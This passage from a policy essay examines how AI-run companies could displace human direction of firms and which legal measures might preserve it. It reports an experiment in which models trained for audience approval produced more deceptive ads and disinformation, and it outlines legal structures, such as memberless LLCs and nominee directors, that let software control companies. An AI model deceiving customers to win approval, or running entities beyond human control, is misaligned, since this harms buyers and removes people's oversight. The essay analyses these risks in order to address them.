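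The paper's summary pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. In the run where deception rose by 14%, Llama won 55.9% of contests. The rise in deception amounts to only about three more misleading advertisements in every thousand.

The extra falsehoods were too few to explain most of Llama's gain in sales. Even if each had turned a loss into a win, they would account for only about 0.3 of the 5.9 points. Qwen's advertisements became more misleading but won hardly any more customers, and Llama's social media posts won more readers while becoming more accurate. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that lying helps to win. It is better evidence that an audience's approval does little to remove lies, because lies became more common in five of the six cases above and the contest did not penalize them.

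People responded much as the simulated customers did. In 925 comparisons of advertisements written by Llama before and after training, they preferred the trained model's version 56.2% of the time. But they only read descriptions. A real buyer who expected silicone and received something else could ask for a refund and warn others. El and Zou's contests had no refunds, reviews or second purchases, so they resemble markets in which buyers learn the truth late or never, as with the harmful lens coating.

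The models were also small and are now old. Newer ones may keep to their instructions better under this kind of training, but companies that use them will have far more data on what customers like.

### Shares, payments, votes and loyal agents

People who lost their wages could still have money if they owned part of the companies that replaced them. With American profits growing almost four times as fast as the economy, someone who held a small piece of every company would be doing well. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, owners' spending would also restore a few of the lost sales. If owners spent half their profits on the product, the seven companies would automate 61% of their tasks instead of 65%. Income from shares keeps people in charge of demand only if they own shares and the companies pay out what they earn.

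Governments could give everyone else a basic income, but in the model this would not slow automation, because a company receives the extra sales whether it automates or not. It might speed automation up, since higher spending attracts new companies and each company then ignores more of the loss its automation causes. A proportional tax on profits would not help either, because the most profitable choice before the tax is still the most profitable after it. Giving workers a share of profits would reduce automation somewhat, but no company would gain by doing so voluntarily. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that only a tax on each automated task would fully solve the problem. In the example, the tax would be $30, the amount that one company's decision to automate a task costs its rivals.

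But a basic income can protect people's influence as buyers without slowing automation. Someone who receives $2,000 a month from the government can refuse to buy bad bread as effectively as someone who earns it. She could no longer put pressure on a company by refusing to work, though, and her power as a customer would depend on whoever set the payment.

Voters could insist that the payment stay high, and a person with no income has as many votes as a billionaire. However, candidates also compete for approval, and El and Zou's models produced more disinformation as they became better at winning votes. Voters also choose only every few years and have to judge many issues at once, while a shopper can switch bakeries the next morning. Votes are therefore better suited to guaranteeing an income than to deciding which bakeries survive.

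AI agents that worked only for their users could give people's purchases more influence over which companies survive. Before ordering the watch case, such an agent could compare the advertisement with the manufacturer's specification and notice that the specification didn't mention silicone. It could also look into things few shoppers have time to check, such as whether people still make a company's main decisions. A buyer who cared about that could tell her agent to pay up to $3 more for glasses from a human-directed company. If enough buyers did the same, human direction would help a company survive.

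Agents might also bargain for their users as workers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider a future in which each worker has an AI agent that negotiates compensation for automation. If the agents won $20 for every automated task, the seven companies would automate about 46% of their tasks instead of 65%. That is still more than would maximize the companies' combined profit, because most of the lost sales fall on rival companies, which have no part in the negotiation.

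It is difficult to make sure that an agent is loyal, because its developer might own a shop, sell advertising or take commissions from sellers. Testers could give the agent the same request twice, once with a commission available from one of the sellers, and see whether its choice changed. Users could not easily run such tests, so they would probably choose the agent they found most pleasant and convincing. El and Zou's experiment suggests that a developer could train for those qualities without making the agent any more honest.

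## How law changes which organizations survive

A shopper can pay $3 extra for glasses from a human-directed company, but that company will survive only if enough other shoppers do the same. A law could keep such companies in business without relying on shoppers. Suppose again that human managers add $3 to the $40 cost of a pair. If a price war pushes the price down to $41, a company that keeps its managers loses $2 on each pair. If the law makes every seller employ managers, a pair costs all of them $43 and the price settles at about $44. Buyers pay $3 more, and no company loses sales because people run it.

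This works only if the managers have real power and the law binds every rival, since one exempt seller could charge $42 and take the whole market. A law could instead return AI-run companies to human direction later, for example when they become insolvent, but it would have to do so as fast as selection favoured the companies still run by AI.

### Human directors

The simplest rule is that a person must sit on the board. Many large American companies register in Delaware, whose *General Corporation Law* requires every director to be a natural person, meaning a human being, not a company. British law requires at least one human director.

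Delaware's rule has a gap because the same section of the code lets a corporation's founding document give the board's powers to someone else. LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, tested this by filing papers for a corporation that would have no board and would be managed by another company, and Delaware accepted them. A filing office's approval isn't a court ruling, but other legal scholars read the law the same way.

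Delaware's rule also covers only corporations. Many American businesses are limited liability companies, or LLCs, whose owners are called members and set most of the rules in a private operating agreement. The law professor Shawn Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, describes how software could control an LLC that has no members at all:

1. A founder creates the LLC and becomes its only member.
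2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC does whatever a particular program decides.
3. The founder transfers the program and its computers to the LLC.
4. The founder withdraws.

Matt Scherer objected that courts would not let an LLC continue without members. New York's law, for example, defines an LLC as an organization of one or more persons. Bayern replied that a definition cannot override a law's working rules, and that New York's rules allow an LLC to continue without members in some situations. Those rules show only that an LLC can lack members for a while, not forever.

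Bayern's other methods do not depend on this argument. A founder can make two LLCs each other's only members and then leave both. An LLC can also have a thousand human members, mostly strangers to one another, and require 990 of them to agree to any change. If the founder pays twenty of them to vote no every time, at most 980 can ever agree, so the software stays in control.

Bayern accepts that these companies would still have to obey ordinary regulation and that legislatures could change the law. But in *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, Author of Autonomous Organizations* (Cambridge University Press, 2021), he says that new laws in Vermont and Wyoming come close to protecting such arrangements.

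The British rule is also easy to satisfy without giving a person any power. LoPucki points out that a company could appoint one human director and two corporate ones, who would outvote the human. It could also hire a nominee director, who agrees to follow instructions and resign on request. Records from four tax havens listed two people as directors of more than 4,000 companies each. Neither could have had more real say over those companies than the manager who signs four hundred AI decisions a day has over those decisions.

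LoPucki also compared the most suitable type of company in eight places outside the United States. Six required a human in some official role, but in all of those except Switzerland and China, that person seemed to be no more than an agent who carries out instructions. Swiss law gives managing directors duties that the owners cannot take away.

Nominee directors cost little, so a rule they can satisfy hardly affects which companies survive. The rule would have more effect if directors were personally liable for decisions made in their name. Few people would accept that risk for thousands of companies they knew nothing about, and those who did would want to see the decisions first. But careful directors cost more, so companies would have a stronger reason to register somewhere without the rule.

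### Companies with assets that courts can seize

Arbel and colleagues propose an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, with AI managers and a known human owner. It would hold property that a court could take.

A public registry would list each A-corp's owner and the digital keys that prove an AI agent is acting for it. The registry could also record limits on an agent's authority, such as a maximum purchase of $10,000 or an expiry date. If an agent tried to spend more, the supplier's computer would reject the order.

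LoPucki doubted that anyone could deter a company controlled by software from pursuing its goals, since no person in charge would fear prison, but he thought outsiders might deter it from using particular methods. Arbel and colleagues need only this second kind of deterrence. An AI-run spectacles company that stood to lose its money and computers over a harmful coating could switch to a safe one and pursue the same profit.

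Companies could adopt the form voluntarily at first, and Arbel and colleagues would attract them with limited liability, under which owners normally lose only what they invested. But a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle never chose to deal with its operator, and some customers prefer not to know who they are dealing with. Arbel and colleagues therefore want the law to eventually require AI agents that take significant actions in public to register. Businesses that dealt with an unregistered agent could share liability for the harm it caused.

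The threat of seizing assets does little to deter a company that has few of them. An A-corp with $50,000 could take a risk that might cause $5 million of damage, because it could lose only 1% of the damage. Courts can already make owners pay when a company has far too little capital, and Arbel and colleagues would accept stricter rules if experience showed the need. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *People and Persons* (2026) suggests strict liability for new AI technologies, like the old rule that keepers of dangerous animals must pay for injuries even if they were careful. It also suggests that insurance might be mandatory.

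Liability can make human approval profitable again. In the earlier bakery example, a better AI system cut the error rate to 1%. A manager's checks then saved the chain $3 an order but cost $4.50, so the chain did better without them. Suppose each wrong order also costs outsiders $400, and a new law makes the chain pay for it. The chain's loss from a wrong order doubles to $800, and the manager's checks now save $6 an order. If the error rate halves again, the saving falls back to $3 and the checks again cost more than they save. Even with liability, the chain does best with whichever checker catches costly mistakes most cheaply, and that could be another AI system.

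Copying makes liability and bans harder to enforce. LoPucki imagines ten jurisdictions that are each 90% likely to ban companies controlled by software. If a company had a copy in each, one copy would survive on average. If the ten decide independently, the chance that at least one copy survives is 65%. A registry would help courts find the copies' owner only if the copies had registered.

The proposal would also affect which companies survive. Arbel and colleagues expect an A-corp that gives its keys to AI agents with conflicting goals to waste its money and fail. The survivors would be companies whose AI managers guard their resources and pursue consistent goals. Those traits would make the companies easier to deter but could also help them last longer. Nothing in this process favours companies that people direct.

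Critics could object that A-corps would speed up human disempowerment. A company that can sign contracts, borrow money and prove its identity in milliseconds will find customers more easily than an anonymous AI agent. As A-corps grew, AI systems would control more of the economy.

Arbel and colleagues reply that automation will produce profits even without A-corps, and those profits might then go to a few AI developers. Governments could tax A-corps and share the money widely. Voters could also ban AI from critical sectors, let A-corps grow only if they had a good record, or require developers to train models differently so that the models do not all have the same goals.

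This is a good answer to the worry that people would become poor. It is less convincing about human direction, because it relies on voters to restore the influence people lose in the market. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments would keep listening to voters once they no longer needed people's work and taxes. Requiring a human owner is a stronger safeguard. An owner who can take out the profits and close the company has more control than anyone has over Bayern's memberless LLC, even if AI makes all the daily decisions.

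Some of the legal groundwork exists. Arbel and colleagues note that Wyoming and Tennessee already recognize organizations governed by software. Brensing (2026), who favours cooperation between human and artificial actors over relying mainly on control, reports that a pilot using EU limited companies is under development.

### Required human oversight

A law can also regulate particular decisions, whoever sits on the board. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, does this for uses of AI it classes as high-risk, including choosing job applicants, dismissing workers and judging whether someone can repay a loan. Developers must design these systems so that a person can stop them and can understand and override their output. Organizations that use the systems must assign this oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. A large company that breaks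 these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Most of the Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and lending, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. On either timetable, it is too early to tell whether the rules have helped human-directed companies survive.

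The Act's oversight rules probably won't do much to restore human influence, because they protect people affected by certain decisions and don't cover most of a company's main decisions. A company could therefore comply fully with the Act and still be run by AI. For example, an AI system could decide to close a bakery, open a factory or stop making spectacles without any person reviewing the choice. The oversight rules would apply if it then chose which workers to dismiss.

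The oversight can also become a formality. The Act requires that the person be able to overrule the system, but it doesn't generally require anyone to approve each decision. It comes closest for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, where two people usually have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Even then, both people can approve whatever the system shows them without checking it. A regulator could test for this by adding known errors to the queue and counting how many the reviewers caught. If they caught almost none, the company would be paying for reviews that provided almost no oversight.

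A broader law might require people to make all the main decisions. Its cost would fall hardest on small companies, because a manager's pay is a larger share of their spending. The law would therefore keep people in charge but make it harder for new rivals to start, unless small companies were exempt or could share a manager. An AI-run group could exploit an exemption by splitting itself into hundreds of small companies.

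### When antitrust law helps and when it gets in the way

Antitrust law can keep AI-run companies from merging into one. If one of two spectacles companies tried to buy the other, a regulator could block the purchase, and customers would still have two sellers to choose from. A regulator is less likely to notice a company that buys hundreds of small rivals one at a time, because many small mergers do not have to be reported in advance.

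Regulators also count separate owners more readily than separate AI models. Two spectacles companies with different owners are legally competitors even if both run on the same model and make the same mistakes. Merger control can therefore preserve the number of companies but not pluralism.

Rules against collusion have a similar gap. American law forbids competitors to agree on prices but generally allows each to watch the others and set its own price. People who arranged price floors by email, as the AI-run vending machines did, would be easy to prosecute. Lee's simulated firms kept prices high without communicating, so a court might find no agreement to punish.

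But the same rules could stop companies from agreeing to keep people in charge. If both spectacles companies promised to employ human managers, neither would lose sales to the other, but the price would rise from $41 to $44, which would look like a cartel to a customer. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, each company gains by breaking a promise to automate less, so a court would have to enforce the promise, and courts do not enforce agreements that antitrust law forbids.

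Even discussing such a promise could be risky. Suppose the heads of several rival companies said publicly, one after another, that businesses should automate more slowly. Customers might sue, claiming the statements amounted to an illegal agreement. The companies might well win, but a cautious lawyer would probably still advise them to say less.

Antitrust regulators could help by publishing guidance on what companies can safely discuss, such as test results on how often human reviewers catch errors. Guidance would be less useful for a binding promise to keep human managers, because it does not normally stop customers from suing. Companies that wanted to make such a promise would probably need a formal antitrust exemption.

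An antitrust exemption would let companies meet to decide how much to automate, but they would also learn a lot about one another's costs, which would help them keep prices high. A law requiring human managers would avoid this problem because the companies wouldn't need to agree with one another. American law generally allows competitors to lobby together for such a law.

### Companies that choose their own law

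The main doubt about all these rules is that companies may avoid them by registering elsewhere. As LoPucki describes, a company can register in one place and do business almost anywhere else, and the law of the place where it registered still governs its internal affairs, including who may run it. A bakery chain that operates only in Ohio can register in Delaware and have Delaware's rules govern its board.

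Governments earn money from registering companies, so they compete for registrations. In 2005, more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue came from selling and renewing them. LoPucki expects governments to offer what he thinks companies want, which is no meaningful regulation. If one state required directors with real power, companies that found this expensive could register elsewhere without moving their operations. Bayern's argument supports the same conclusion, since his memberless LLC needs only one state willing to allow it.

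Governments also don't always know who controls a company, which makes it hard to tell whether any person does. When LoPucki wrote, a bill to make American companies name the people who control them had been before Congress for nine years. Congress later passed such a law, but Arbel and colleagues note that companies formed in the United States are now exempt from reporting.

LoPucki concluded that governments would have to stop competing to sell registrations, and he thought this unlikely. His argument is strongest for rules about boards and members, because the place where a company registers determines those rules. It is much weaker for rules about what a company does to people in a particular market. The EU's AI Act applies to a foreign company if people in the EU use its system's output, so the company can't escape the Act by registering in the Cayman Islands. LoPucki also accepts that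 a government can seize any assets a company keeps on its territory.

Large markets can also spread their rules abroad. Companies that want European customers often find it cheaper to follow European rules everywhere than to run two systems, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the Brussels effect. Arbel and colleagues expect that if a few major jurisdictions required A-corps to register, others would similarly have a strong incentive to adopt compatible rules so that their companies could trade in those markets.

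A large jurisdiction could use the same power to protect human direction by requiring that humans control the main decisions of any company selling to its residents, wherever the company is registered. Inspectors would have to check who really made those decisions, which is harder than testing a product. A company abroad could have a human manager rehearse answers for the inspectors. The jurisdiction might have to require records of decisions that people had overruled, and punish false records severely.

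A large market's power over a company also depends on its share of the company's profit. Suppose the market requires humans to direct the whole company, and complying would cost the company 5% of its worldwide profit. The company will comply as long as the market supplies more than 5% of that profit. If the market supplies 20% today, but profit there grows by 2% a year and profit elsewhere by 10%, its share will fall below 5% after about 21 years, and the company will then make more by leaving.

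A narrower condition would stay effective for longer. If people had to direct only the part of the company that served the market, the cost of complying would shrink along with the market's share of the company's business. The company could set up a human-directed branch for European customers and let AI run the rest.
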